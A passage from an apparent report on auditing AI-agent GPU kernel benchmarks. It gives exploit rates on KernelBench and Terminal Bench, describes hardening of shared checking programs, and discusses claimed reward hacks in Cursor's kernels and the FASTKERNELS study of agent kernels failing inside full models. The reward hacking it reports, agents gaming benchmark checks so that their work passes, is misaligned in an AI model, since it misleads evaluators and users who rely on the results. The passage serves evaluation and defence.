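| KernelBench, no hints (Gemini 3.1 Pro) | 76% | 0% |
| KernelBench, no hints (Claude Opus 4.7) | 61% | 0% |
| Terminal Bench, known exploits (Gemini 3.1 Pro) | 50% | 39% |
| Terminal Bench, no hints (Gemini 3.1 Pro) | 39% | 17% |

The difference between the benchmarks probably comes from how they check answers. All 100 KernelBench tasks in the study share one checking program, so a repair made for one task protects the others. Terminal Bench has varied command-line tasks, and most of each check is specific to its task. The KernelBench results come from attacks on a single task, matrix multiplication, so they are good evidence about the shared checking program but not about faults that depend on the calculation, such as a shortcut that works only for positive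 numbers.

The loop also introduced an error that would have penalized honest contestants. On KernelBench, the team saved time by using the reference solution as the solver. The fixer then blocked a standard PyTorch function for compiling GPU code, and nothing detected this because the reference solution doesn't use that function. A designer who hardens a check this way should test it on several correct programs that use different methods.

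### Trying the program in real use

Other developers sometimes do the next part of the audit, because they examine competing results. doubleAI's *WarpSpeed approaches Speed of Light on Blackwell* (2026) presents results from one day of automated search on the 235 problems in *SOL-ExecBench*. The resulting kernels beat NVIDIA's optimised baselines on 90% of the problems, with an average speedup of 2.24×. Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, had earlier run its agents on the same problems for three weeks and achieved an average speedup of 1.38×.

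doubleAI's kernels were faster than Cursor's on nearly every problem. It attributes the largest exceptions to reward hacks in Cursor's kernels, even though both companies' kernels had to pass the benchmark's hardened harness. doubleAI sells a competing system, so an independent auditor should confirm the finding. Cursor's overall result is a geometric mean over 235 problems, so a few hacks would hardly change it, but they would badly mislead someone who wants to use one of those kernels.

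A kernel can also produce correct results in a benchmark without gaming it, but fail in the software it was meant for. Oliaro, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested this in *FASTKERNELS* with five AI agents, which worked for 6,900 hours in total. The agents wrote replacements for kernels in 11 AI models, including language models, image generators and an object detector. The baseline was the kernels that production software already uses. The team first tested each replacement alone and then put the successful ones into complete models.

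Four of the agents achieved average speedups of 1.6× to 6.6× in the separate tests. The team tried two sets of kernels from each of the five agents in 11 models, and only 22 of the 110 combinations (20%) ran correctly without changes. In 86% of the cases where the team could identify why a kernel had to be removed, the kernel either conflicted with the software that compiles the model or crashed on an input size that the separate tests had never used. Other kernels passed every separate test but spoiled the model's output. For example, one image generator produced only textures.

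Kernels can also fail when they run together. The agents had written 71 successful replacements for whole layers of a model, but 26 of them gave wrong results when run with the same agent's smaller kernels. When the agents wrote the layers on top of their finished smaller kernels, they ended up with 80 correct layers instead of 45.

After removing the kernels that crashed or broke a model, the team measured average speedups of 0.96× to 1.25× for complete models. Part of this drop is expected, because each kernel takes up only part of a model's running time. The largest gains, such as 2.2× for the object detector, came where the new kernels accounted for most of the running time. Language models stayed within 6% of their original speed.

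Testing in complete models also changed the ranking. Claude Code matched or beat an agent called KDA on both correctness and speed in the separate tests, but KDA's overall score was three times as high in complete models. Their speedups were similar (1.13× for KDA and 1.09× for Claude Code), but KDA's kernels worked in all 11 models and Claude Code's in only six. Both agents used the same underlying Claude model, but KDA added steps for planning and review.

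A test of a complete model needs its own tolerance, because two correct runs can give different outputs. With a language model, one different word can change everything that follows, so Oliaro and colleagues give the production version and the version with the new kernel the same preceding text and compare only their choice of the next word. They also run the production version again in a new process and measure how much its two runs differ. The new kernel gets full credit for an output if its difference from the production version is no larger than the 95th percentile of the differences between the production runs. An auditor can use the same method on any program whose output normally varies between runs.
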